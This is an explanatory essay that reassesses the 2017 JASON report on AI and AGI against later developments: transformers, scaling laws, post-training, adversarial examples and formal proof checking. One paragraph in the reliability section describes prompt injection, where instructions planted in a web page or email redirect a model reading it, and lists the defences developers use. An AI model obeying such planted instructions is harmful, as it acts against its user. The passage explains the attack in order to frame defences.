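# The 2017 JASON report on AI and AGI, judged in hindsight

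## What the 2017 report was and what it judged

JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, wrote *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD* for the Department of Defense. The unclassified study of artificial intelligence (AI) came out in January 2017, a few years into the boom in deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. JASON took the boom seriously and told the Pentagon to invest in deep learning. But it also judged that deep learning depended on labelled data (training examples paired with the correct answer), was weak on reliability and verification, and showed no sign of leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the whole range of human abilities. Researchers at Google changed the field five months later, in June 2017,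 when they published the transformer, the network design on which large language models run.

JASON was formed around 1960, after the launch of Sputnik, to have leading scientists work on defence problems. Its members choose their own successors, and theoretical physicists predominate. JASON named no individual authors for the AI study, so it is hard to say how many of them worked on AI themselves. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit, runs the group's contracts and meetings. That arrangement nearly ended in April 2019, when the Pentagon dropped the contract, according to Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019). Congress then directed the department to keep consulting the group, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides*. A Pentagon contracting notice in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* shows that JASON was still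 at work in 2026, with about 70 members.

### What the Pentagon asked

The sponsor was the office of Stephen Welby, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The department was counting on AI for what it called the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to gain an advantage over rivals of nearly equal strength, for instance with systems that react faster than people can. The statement of work for the study was more ambitious than that. Its premise was that intelligent robots did reasonably well in narrow, well-specified settings and poorly in the open, uncertain ones that matter most to the military. To get past this, the officials wrote, they had to develop "the science base for general machine intelligence". They put four questions to JASON, which answered them in an appendix:

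1. Had researchers made the breakthroughs that a general intelligence would need to acquire knowledge and organise it for inference? "Generally speaking, no." Progress was enormous, but it went forward one domain at a time.
2. Was there enough progress to create elements of general intelligence for reasoning, planning and problem solving in large, uncertain, open domains? Deep learning worked in some such domains, most notably self-driving vehicles in cities. JASON added that nobody had got there by creating elements of general intelligence.
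3. Did scientists understand social cognition well enough to build systems that users would trust, and systems that could represent a user's goals, plans and perspective? On trust the answer was a flat no. On representing users' goals JASON saw considerable potential, with a warning about reliability.
4. Could anyone verify that AI agents would do what people wanted, with enough security and control built in? The methods were immature, and JASON saw an opportunity for the department to help turn AI into a true engineering discipline.

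The second answer is odd, because a car that copes with city traffic is a fair example of what the sponsor had asked about: a machine working in an open and partly unknown environment. JASON still declined to count it towards general intelligence. The group also pointed out that no element of the Third Offset Strategy depended on AGI. The Pentagon had asked for a route to AGI, but the report was mostly a primer on deep learning, with advice to keep AGI spending modest.

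### Whom JASON heard

Seventeen speakers briefed JASON on 27 and 28 June and 6 July 2016. Nine were academics and seven were officials or government researchers. Peter Norvig of Google was the only one from industry, and his slides supplied some of the illustrations for JASON's chapter on reliability. Seven of the 17 talk titles mentioned general or human-level intelligence, and only one mentioned deep learning. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke on the last day about "Prospects for General Intelligence". JASON published the titles of the talks but not their contents, so readers cannot tell from the list what Russell argued or how much of it the group accepted. JASON thanked the speakers for shaping its perspective and said they bore no responsibility for its findings.

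All the briefings were unclassified. JASON looked only at basic research and heard nothing about the department's own development programmes. This led journalists at the time to ask whether the military might have a secret AGI project, but the small number of speakers from industry looks like the more serious gap. JASON itself found that, increasingly, only large organisations with big labelled data sets and many graphics chips could do cutting-edge research. Norvig was the only speaker from such a company. It is unclear whether hearing from more of his peers would have changed the conclusions.

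### How a deep neural network learns

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes several input numbers $x_i$, multiplies each by a weight $w_i$, adds the results together with a constant $b$ (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple function $f$:

$$a = f\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

A common choice for $f$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The kink at zero lets each layer bend the data a little further, until a straight line can separate categories that no straight line could separate before. If every neuron only multiplied and added, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear transformation, and the extra layers would contribute nothing.

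Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A "deep" network has many layers. In a network that classifies photographs, the first layer holds the brightness values of the pixels, and the last has one neuron for each possible answer. ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that made deep learning famous, has 1,000 possible answers.

Training sets the weights. They start out random. An engineer feeds in an example $x$ whose correct answer $y$ is known, and the network computes its output $a$. An error function measures the gap, in the simplest case $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-a)^2$. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that shrinks the error:

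$$\delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take a single neuron with one weight of 0.5 and no bias. An input of 2 gives an output of 1. If the correct answer is 2, the error is 0.5 and its slope with respect to the weight is −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.7, the output rises to 1.4, and the error falls to 0.18. In a deep network, it is hard to work out how much a weight in an early layer contributed to the error at the output. Back-propagation does this by starting from that error and applying the chain rule backwards, one layer at a time. Engineers repeat the procedure over the whole training set, often many times, and then test the network on examples they had kept aside.

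For most applications in 2016, people supplied the correct answer $y$ by labelling the examples by hand. The training procedure sets the final weights, of which there are millions or billions, and an engineer who reads through them learns very little about what the network will do with a new input. JASON's worries about data stem from the need for $y$, and its worries about reliability stem from the difficulty of interpreting the weights.

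### Descriptions, forecasts and advice

The JASON report ends with eleven findings and six recommendations. Some of the findings describe the field at the time, others are forecasts, and a couple are advice. The table groups the findings by subject. Because they include few forecasts, several of the forecasts in the third column come from elsewhere in the report.

| Subject | Description of 2016 | Forecast | Advice |
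|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Deep networks are "dependent today" on large labelled sets; substitutes work in special cases | Generative probabilistic models may manage with much less data | Label and save the military's own data; give researchers shared labelled sets |
| Reliability | Deep networks are immature on reliability, verification and resistance to attack; most models need retraining | These qualities may be intrinsically hard for deep learning | Support a discipline of AI engineering; fit purchasing rules to retraining |
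| Methods | Deep networks are "winning the race" and beat typical human performance on many tasks | They will probably become components of hybrid systems | Fund the fastest-moving areas, deep learning among them |
| AGI | Not a rapidly advancing area; a small part of AI's relevance to defence | Deep learning "may impact AGI only modestly"; the line between AI and AGI will keep moving | Keep AGI research modest; put significant money into AI that assists people |
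| Hardware | Commercial graphics chips make training practical | Special-purpose chips could run trained networks more efficiently | Provide shared computing; look for uses in embedded devices |
| Military use | Assistance to people is closer to realisation than AGI | AI will be integral to most future defence systems | Keep a research portfolio and expert staff |

It is fairer to judge JASON's recommendation on labelling by later events than its finding about dependence on hand-made labels. The finding says "dependent today", which describes 2016, and JASON never wrote that the dependence would last. A later training method that works without hand-made labels therefore cannot make it false. The recommendation depends more on what happened later, because money spent on labelling pays off best if labels stay scarce and necessary for some years.

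The report's two accounts of self-driving vehicles are hard to reconcile, so at least one was probably wrong when it was published. JASON wrote in its executive summary that policy, more than technology, was now holding these vehicles back. But in the chapter on military uses, it wrote that after millions of hours on the road, performance was "only now becoming acceptable in benign environments", and that autonomous ground vehicles for the military would take at least a decade of hard work.

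The ten-year figure for military vehicles is one of the few timescales JASON gave. For AGI it gave no date or probability. A reader in 2017 could have taken its forecast that deep learning "may impact AGI only modestly" to cover the next ten years or the next fifty. The nearest thing to a date is a passage JASON quoted from the AI100 panel, a group of prominent AI researchers, who thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely "in the near future".

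The forecast has a second weakness, which is its definition of AGI. JASON introduced AGI as machines "capable of sustaining long-term goals and intent" and, in the same sentence, as machines that can perform any intellectual task that a human being can. It took the second wording from Wikipedia and presented it as a more general version of the first, but the two describe different properties. A system that could do any intellectual job on request, but had no goals between requests, would meet only the second definition. A much less capable machine that persistently pursued a project of its own would meet only the first.

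JASON judged progress towards AGI sometimes by breadth and sometimes by whether machines set their own goals, without noting the switch. It told the sponsor that progress remained domain-specific, which is a judgment about breadth. The sponsor also cared about breadth, since the statement of work asked for robust, versatile agents. But JASON judged existing weapons, such as a South Korean sentry robot that can demand a password and shoot, by their goals. It wrote that such machines were "not even a small step" towards AGI because they follow rules and do not set aims for themselves. Anyone asking whether AGI has come closer since 2017 has to say which property they mean, because the answer may well differ between the two.

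JASON also found that AI successes keep shifting the boundary between AI and AGI, and predicted that this would continue. If people reclassify each new ability as ordinary AI once a machine has it, AGI stays distant by definition, whatever machines can do. JASON did not consider how this reclassification affected its own forecast.

### The press in January 2017

Steven Aftergood, who wrote a newsletter on government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, first reported on the JASON study on 11 January in Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017). Most of his account is careful quotation, and he gave proper space to the reliability problem. He added his own comment that sentient machines were "still somewhere far over the horizon" and might always remain fiction.

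The bigger outlets followed the next week and focused on whether AI was dangerous. The main story was Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*. JASON had actually told the Pentagon that the claimed existential threats seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists, and that such fears did not match the directions in which AI research was moving fastest. The headline turned this opinion about the current state of the field into a prediction. Motherboard also cited drones that the public sees as killer robots as an example of these existential threats, although JASON had discussed public suspicion of armed drones separately.

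The Verge's headline, *Scientists advising the US military say fears of an AI existential threat are 'uninformed'*, was closer to the text. It left out the attribution to "most computer scientists", but this hardly distorts JASON's position, since the group plainly shared that view. The article itself was less accurate. It described JASON as scathing about the idea of AI running complex military systems in the manner of Skynet, the malevolent network in the *Terminator* films, and presented AGI as close to impossible. JASON did not mention Skynet or call AGI nearly impossible.

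Each of these accounts added an estimate of how far away AGI was, which JASON had not given. Motherboard even attributed to JASON the view that human-like autonomy was a long way off, "if not impossible". The firmest statement came from Andrew Owen Martin, a technical analyst outside JASON whom Motherboard interviewed. He said that AGI was "not even possible" and compared it to digging a tunnel to the moon.

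## Labelled data, scale and the arrival of language models

JASON thought the lack of large labelled data sets was "perhaps the biggest obstacle" to using deep learning in a particular application. In 2016 it often was. JASON listed ways to work with a small labelled set. An engineer could train a network on the 1.2 million labelled photographs of ImageNet, freeze the layers that detect visual features, and retrain only the last few layers on the small set. The engineer could also turn one labelled picture into 1,250 by cropping, mirroring, warping and recolouring it.

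In the same section, JASON described two ways of training a network without hand-made labels. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, which serves as the correct answer, so any data set counts as labelled. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. JASON explained that engineers could train one by presenting the next word as the correct answer, and that its memory could then help to translate the sentence or answer questions about it. This is close to how large language models are built. JASON gave this method one paragraph, under the heading of coping with small data sets, and left training on unlabelled data out of its chapter on hardware.

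### Raw text as training data

Next-word prediction is a form of self-supervised learning, in which the raw data supply the correct answers. Cut a sentence off after "the capital of France is", and the next word of the original text is the label. Every word of every document yields an exercise like this. The network gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training lowers the average error

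$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 adds 1.39 to the sum, and a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.69. A network can lower this error a good deal by picking up grammar. To lower it further it has to pick up facts and some reasoning, because these also help to predict how a text goes on.

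Recurrent networks were poorly suited to doing this on a huge scale. They process words one at a time, in order, whereas graphics chips are fast because they do many calculations at once.

### How the transformer's attention works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, did away with the running memory. In their transformer, each token draws directly on the others. The network computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, which stands for the kind of information the token needs, a key, which stands for the kind it can offer, and a value, which holds the information itself. With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens stacked into the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the calculation is

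$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

To process the word "it" in "the dog chased the ball until it burst", the network multiplies the query of "it" by the key of each token, number by number, and adds up the products. A high total means a good match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is how many numbers a key contains, stops the totals from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax function then turns the scaled totals into positive weights that sum to 1. If the scaled totals were 2 for "ball" and 0 for "dog", and there were no other tokens, the weights would be $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$ and 0.12. The output for "it" is the weighted average of the tokens' values, so most of its information comes from "ball".

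All the tokens go through this calculation at the same time, however long the text. In a model that generates text, a mask hides the later tokens from each position so that the network cannot copy the token it is meant to predict. One pass over a passage can then train the network to predict the next token at every position.

JASON had also written about "attention", but used the word for a different technique, in which a simple network picks out the interesting regions of an image and a more complex one processes only those, ignoring the sky and the ground.

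In other respects, the first transformer matched JASON's description of the field. Vaswani and colleagues trained it on labelled data, which consisted of 4.5 million English sentences with German translations and 36 million with French ones. Their larger version took three and a half days to train on one machine with eight NVIDIA P100 graphics chips. JASON had used a machine with eight of the same chips as its example of a fast training platform. The field departed from JASON's description when OpenAI trained a transformer on unlabelled text.

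### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, had 12 transformer layers, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). It had about 100 million parameters (weights and biases). According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, and GPT-3 had 175 billion and was trained on 570 gigabytes.

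This training on raw text, or pretraining, did not at first remove the need for labels. Engineers still had to fine-tune the model for each task, which meant training it further on labelled examples. Three years after the JASON study, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) still described this as a major limitation, because a new task typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

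Brown and colleagues put the examples in the prompt instead. For example, a user types a few English words with their French translations, then another English word, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which left room for 10 to 100 examples. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several. The best fine-tuned system, which could also look things up in a store of documents, had scored 68.0%. On Natural Questions, a harder test of the same kind, GPT-3 reached only 29.9%, against 44.5% for that system. A bug had also left some test material in the training text, although the team's checks suggested that this made little difference on most tests. Still, the number of labelled examples needed per task had fallen from thousands to a few dozen or none, with some loss of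 accuracy.

### The arithmetic of scale

JASON estimated that training a network took between $10^{18}$ and $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, based on $10^6$ to $10^8$ training examples, 1,000 passes over the data and $10^9$ to $10^{10}$ operations per example. This range was fair for image recognition but already slightly low for translation. Vaswani and colleagues listed two earlier translation systems that had needed $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ and $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations.

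For language models there is a simpler rule, from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Back-propagation costs about twice as much again, so the total is six. With $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, the computation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

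GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which required $6 \times 1.75\times10^{11} \times 3\times10^{11} \approx 3.15\times10^{23}$ operations, about 315 times JASON's upper figure. JASON had noted that engineers sized their networks to train within two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics chips. Sixteen chips of the speed JASON assumed, running at full speed, would have taken about 62 years to train GPT-3.

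OpenAI had a reason to expect that so much computation would pay off. JASON had written of a "triad" in image recognition: to improve accuracy, the training set, the network and the hardware had to grow together. Kaplan and colleagues found the same for language and put numbers on it. When data and computation are plentiful, the prediction error follows

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

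where $N_c$ is a constant. Doubling the parameters lowers the error by only 5%, and going from the size of GPT-2 to that of GPT-3 should lower it by about 30%. The gains are small, but a company can estimate them before it spends the money. Brown and colleagues found that the trend in computation held with little deviation over a further hundredfold increase. It remains a fitted curve with no guarantee behind it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models, whose slopes can differ from one setting to another.

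Kaplan's team advised spending most of any extra computation on a larger network. With ten times the computation, the network should grow more than fivefold and the data slightly less than twofold. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that network and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that used as much computation as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. JASON's worked example had also doubled the network and the training set together, which turned out to be the better rule, though JASON had no measurements to support it.

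With a quarter of Gopher's parameters and four times its data, Chinchilla had 16 times as many training tokens per parameter. Developers have since trained small models on many more tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to *UberWeb* (2026). That is about 21,000 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. Training Qwen3-1.7B therefore took more computation than training GPT-3, which has about 100 times as many parameters.

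| System | Year | Training operations | Multiple of $10^{21}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, larger version | 2017 | 2.3 × $10^{19}$ | 0.023 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.15 × $10^{23}$ | 315 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2025 | 3.7 × $10^{23}$ | 370 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × $10^{26}$ | 500,000 |

The research group Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and lists its training run as the largest known. Epoch AI also found that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so some company has probably passed Grok 4 by now. Training runs have also become longer, and if the trend Epoch AI measured continues, the largest will last about nine months by around 2027.

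### Whether the text is running out

Once developers could train on raw text, they began to worry about running out of that too. Leading models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), and some prominent researchers say that good human-written text has already run out. Epoch AI, which Stanford HAI cites, projects that it will run out between 2026 and 2032.

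The obvious substitute is synthetic data, meaning text that AI systems write. Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that it can make up for a shortage of real text in pretraining. Mixing the two can speed up training, sometimes five to ten times, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data. Cleaning the data looks more promising. Stanford HAI credits pruning and removing duplicates for the results of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but which it calls comparable on several benchmarks. "Comparable" seems generous for mathematics, since OLMo 3 scores 78.1% and Grok 4 scores 92.7% in Stanford HAI's own chart for the AIME 2025 contest.

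### Who can do the research

JASON's finding that cutting-edge research increasingly needed large organisations has held up well. Of the models that Epoch AI classed as notable in 2025, Stanford HAI counted 93 from companies and two from universities. Five labs made up the frontier in computing power late that year, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

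JASON was right that graphics chips would be decisive, but large labelled data sets mattered less than it expected. Common Crawl, an archive of unlabelled web pages that anyone can download, supplied 60% of GPT-3's training mix.

The finding also needs qualifying, because large organisations have a near-monopoly on building the biggest models but not on research. Epoch AI points out that the top labs do not use most of the world's AI computing power, though their share may grow. Much of the computing power they do use goes on experiments before the final training run, so a competitor who learns what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost, as Epoch AI argues elsewhere. The transformer, probably the most important advance since JASON wrote, came from a very large company, but its main results needed only one machine with eight chips.

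### Human feedback as labelled data

One could object that labels never went away. A model fresh from pretraining merely continues text, and companies make it into an assistant by further training, or post-training, much of which relies on people. Specialists write good answers for the model to imitate. Raters compare two replies and choose the better one. Their choices train a second network to give each reply a score $r$, usually on the assumption that a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability

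$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and the company then trains the model to produce replies with high scores. Each comparison is a label in JASON's sense, since a person supplied the answer.

The objection is right about the kind of data, but how much of it was used is hard to establish. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data for several of their largest systems. It also found that synthetic data works well in post-training, despite its limits in pretraining, so machines can take over some of the labelling.

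Reinforcement learning reduces the need for worked answers in another way. The model tries a task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For a mathematics problem, people need to supply only the question and a way of checking the result. The model writes the text it learns from, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per parameter for writing each token and six for learning from it. JASON wrote in 2017 that reinforcement learning could do without huge labelled data sets, and cited a Google DeepMind system that learned 43 Atari games from the screen and the score, and beat human players at about half of them.

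Developers also use labels differently now. In 2016 they typically used a labelled dataset to train a network for one task. Today they use ratings to adjust a model that has already learned a great deal from raw text, which can improve its replies on many tasks at once. JASON's advice that the Pentagon save operational data looks better than it did in 2017, because unlabelled records can now be used for pretraining. Labelling is still useful for fine-tuning and testing, but a set of labels fits only the tasks its makers had in mind.

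### The Bayesian alternative

For problems with little data, JASON favoured Bayesian generative models. Here a person writes a program that produces imitation data through a series of random choices, and the computer works backwards from real data to the choices that probably lay behind them. JASON's main example was a 2015 system by Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum, which learned to recognise handwritten characters from one example of each. Their program draws a character by choosing how many strokes to make, what shape they have and where they go. If $z$ stands for these choices and $x$ for the image, Bayes' rule gives

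$$P(z \mid x) \propto P(x \mid z)\,P(z)$$

where $P(z)$ is the probability that the program makes those choices and $P(x \mid z)$ is the probability that they produce this image. One image narrows down $z$ enough to recognise the same character in someone else's handwriting. The program could also draw new versions of a character, which JASON found virtually indistinguishable from human ones.

The other example was NET-VISA, which Stuart Russell and colleagues developed for the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban through 147 seismic stations. Its generative model describes natural seismic events, and the system flags events that don't fit. JASON cited a prediction that it would miss about 60% fewer nuclear events than the existing, labour-intensive system. The case for a Bayesian model is strong here because nuclear tests are so rare that a bigger labelling budget would buy almost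 no new examples.

Both systems save on data because people already understood pen strokes and seismic signals well enough to program models of them. Nobody has written a comparable program for conversation. GPT-3 also learned tasks from a handful of examples, without a hand-written model of each, but only after training on 300 billion tokens. Whether that counts as needing less data depends on the user. Someone with access to a finished language model doesn't have to repeat the pretraining, but a seismologist whose problem hardly appears in any text gains little from it. JASON's finding that Bayesian models can manage with much less data was correct, and its view that they suited defence problems still makes sense for narrow ones with well-understood physics. Pretraining on raw text has been a far better general answer to the shortage of labels.

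### The tip bag

JASON's report included a photograph of a street scene with an accordion player. In 2016, neural networks could outline one person in it, estimate the pose of another, connect the player with the accordion and reconstruct a half-hidden bench. No machine could yet discuss whether someone else in the scene was going to drop money into the musician's tip bag. JASON said people might think this required general intelligence, but that a future data set with a wide enough range of human activities might let deep-learning systems discuss the question plausibly.

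It was a good guess. Leading models now accept a photograph and a question about it, and Stanford HAI reported in April 2026 that several of them match or exceed human baselines in multimodal reasoning, which combines images with text. JASON asked only for a plausible discussion, which is all a person could offer, since the photograph does not show what happens next. However, benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of how well models interpret street scenes, and models are less reliable at some visual tasks than others. The best model in Stanford HAI's comparison read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, so a sensible-sounding answer about the tip bag could still rest on a misreading of the picture.

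## Reliability, verification and hybrid systems

JASON used the term "ilities" for the qualities that engineers expect of a finished product, including reliability, maintainability, verifiability and "attackability", meaning how easily an opponent can make the system fail. It judged deep learning weak on all of them and thought this might keep the Pentagon from using the technology, above all in lethal weapons.

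To show how far the field had to go, JASON borrowed a scheme that the computer scientist Mary Shaw had applied to software in 1990. In the first stage, virtuosos and talented amateurs practise a craft. In the second, the commercial stage, skilled workers make products for sale using procedures found by trial and error. Professional engineering begins only when a science supports those procedures and trained people can analyse designs quantitatively. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, had developed in this way from an art form into a rigorous discipline. JASON placed deep learning early in the commercial stage and doubted that it would follow the same path.

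JASON's doubt concerned a network's weights, not the code that trains it, which programmers can write as carefully as any other code. The weights depend on the training data, the order of that data and the training algorithm. Two networks trained differently for the same job will have different weights and will probably produce different outputs for unusual inputs. Because the weights are also so hard to interpret, nobody can know how a network will respond to every possible input. JASON therefore concluded that the "ilities" might be intrinsically hard for deep learning.

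This is mostly right but incomplete. Nobody can test ordinary software on every input either, but a programmer can still prove that a sorting program always puts a list in order, because the code divides the problem into cases and "in order" has an exact definition. A network that recognises pandas has neither advantage. JASON stressed the unreadable weights, but the missing definition may be the deeper problem. Even if engineers could read every weight, they could not prove that a network recognises pandas correctly until someone defined a panda in terms of pixels.

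### The panda and the gibbon

JASON took its main example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). A network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern that looks like random noise, scaled so that no input value changed by more than 0.007. The new picture still looks like the same panda to a person, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

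According to JASON, this happens because images occupy a space of millions of dimensions, where the boundaries between categories are so intricate that "there will always be pockets which are misclassified". Goodfellow and colleagues had argued nearly the opposite, that it happens because the network is too simple, with an output that responds almost linearly to small changes in the input.

Their argument starts from the weighted sum inside a neuron. Suppose someone shifts every input by a small amount $\varepsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every shift then pushes the sum the same way, and the total change is

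$$\Delta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. Take $\varepsilon = 0.007$ and $m = 0.01$. With 100 inputs the sum changes by 0.007, which hardly matters. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 3 million inputs, and there the sum changes by 210. Random noise of the same strength does far less, because the pushes mostly cancel. If all the weights are the same size, the typical change is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.12. The figure of 210 is probably too high for a real network, since weights tend to be smaller where a neuron has more inputs, but a pattern fitted to the weights would still have about 1,700 times the effect of random noise.

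Goodfellow and colleagues also tried this on a purely linear classifier, which has no intricate boundaries. It told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and adding a fitted pattern, stronger than the one in the panda picture, raised that to 99%. So JASON reproduced their picture alongside the kind of explanation they had rejected. A few weeks after JASON's briefings, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted".

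Later research has been more favorable to JASON. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a method for calculating exactly how a network's output changes along a straight line from one input to another. Between an ordinary image and its altered version, the output changed slope more often than it did in a random direction, whereas the linear explanation predicts almost no changes in slope.

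In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) studied artificial data consisting of points on two spheres of different sizes in many dimensions. They proved a limit on how far the average point can lie from the nearest error. For a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the limit is roughly $z/\sqrt{n}$, where $z$ depends only on the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, $z$ is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the average point lies within about 0.10 of an error, while two points picked at random are about 1.41 apart. The limit holds for every possible model, so the only way to raise it on these data is to make fewer errors. It may not hold for photographs, which may not behave like spheres.

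*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists linearity as one of the most widely accepted explanations, along with several competing ones. JASON's "always" was too confident for 2017 and remains unproven for real images. The example alone is enough to support JASON's practical warning, because it shows that a system can do well on ordinary test images and still be vulnerable to someone looking for errors.

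### What has improved

The paper that JASON cited already contained a partial remedy, which JASON did not mention. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on both normal and altered images of handwritten digits, and its error rate on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise left the rate at 86% to 90%, as the arithmetic above would suggest. The improved network's wrong answers still had a high average confidence of 81.4%.

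Defences for language models also make failures rarer without ruling them out. The best-known weakness is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that somebody else has put in a web page or email it is reading for its user. The model receives the user's request and the web page as one sequence of tokens, with no firm barrier between instructions and information. Developers now screen what models read, train them to ignore such instructions, and have them ask for a person's approval before risky actions, but no developer can yet promise that these measures will always work.

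Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, has come further than JASON seems to have expected. Researchers can now find patterns of activity in a language model that correspond to recognisable concepts, change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening those patterns, and trace some of the steps behind an answer. This helps them find faults, but they are still far from being able to predict how the model will respond to every input.

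More capable AI systems have not automatically been more reliable. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof checker Lean, wrote in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that nearly half of AI-generated code failed basic security tests and that newer, larger models did little better than their predecessors. He has an interest in promoting formal verification, and his February figures may already be out of date. Compilers were JASON's example of a craft that had matured into engineering, so one of his cases bears directly on Shaw's stages. Parallel AI agents had written a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and nobody had formally verified it.

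Deep learning has advanced within Shaw's commercial stage but has not left it. Scaling laws, which predict a model's average error, are the kind of quantitative analysis that Shaw's third stage requires, but no comparable formula predicts how often the finished model will fail at a particular job.

### Proof checkers as supervisors

Because networks are prone to error, JASON suggested building them into larger, hybrid systems in which other parts have "supervisory roles". Its examples fit this suggestion badly. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined networks with a search through possible moves, but the search was there to improve its play. Generative adversarial networks set one neural network against another, so the supervising network is as opaque as the one it supervises. JASON came closer to later developments in a footnote. It had listed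 direct computation on symbols among the areas not ready to leap forward, but added there that symbolic methods for formally checking software and hardware were "a lively and important sub-field".

Lean belongs to that tradition. A user writes a theorem and its proof in a precise language, and a small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and what came before. The kernel rejects invalid proofs, however many a language model submits. People who rely on an accepted proof must trust the kernel and the wording of the theorem, but not the model.

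On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could have refereed that by reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day on four grounds:

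- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of those checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that another independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

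*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide, reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses and relies on the formal proof rather than proving any of them outright. Mathematicians therefore knew that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true before they could explain why. JASON had listed "it is not necessary to understand why or how" among the dogmas of deep learning, with some disapproval. A proof checker makes that attitude much safer, at least for theorems.

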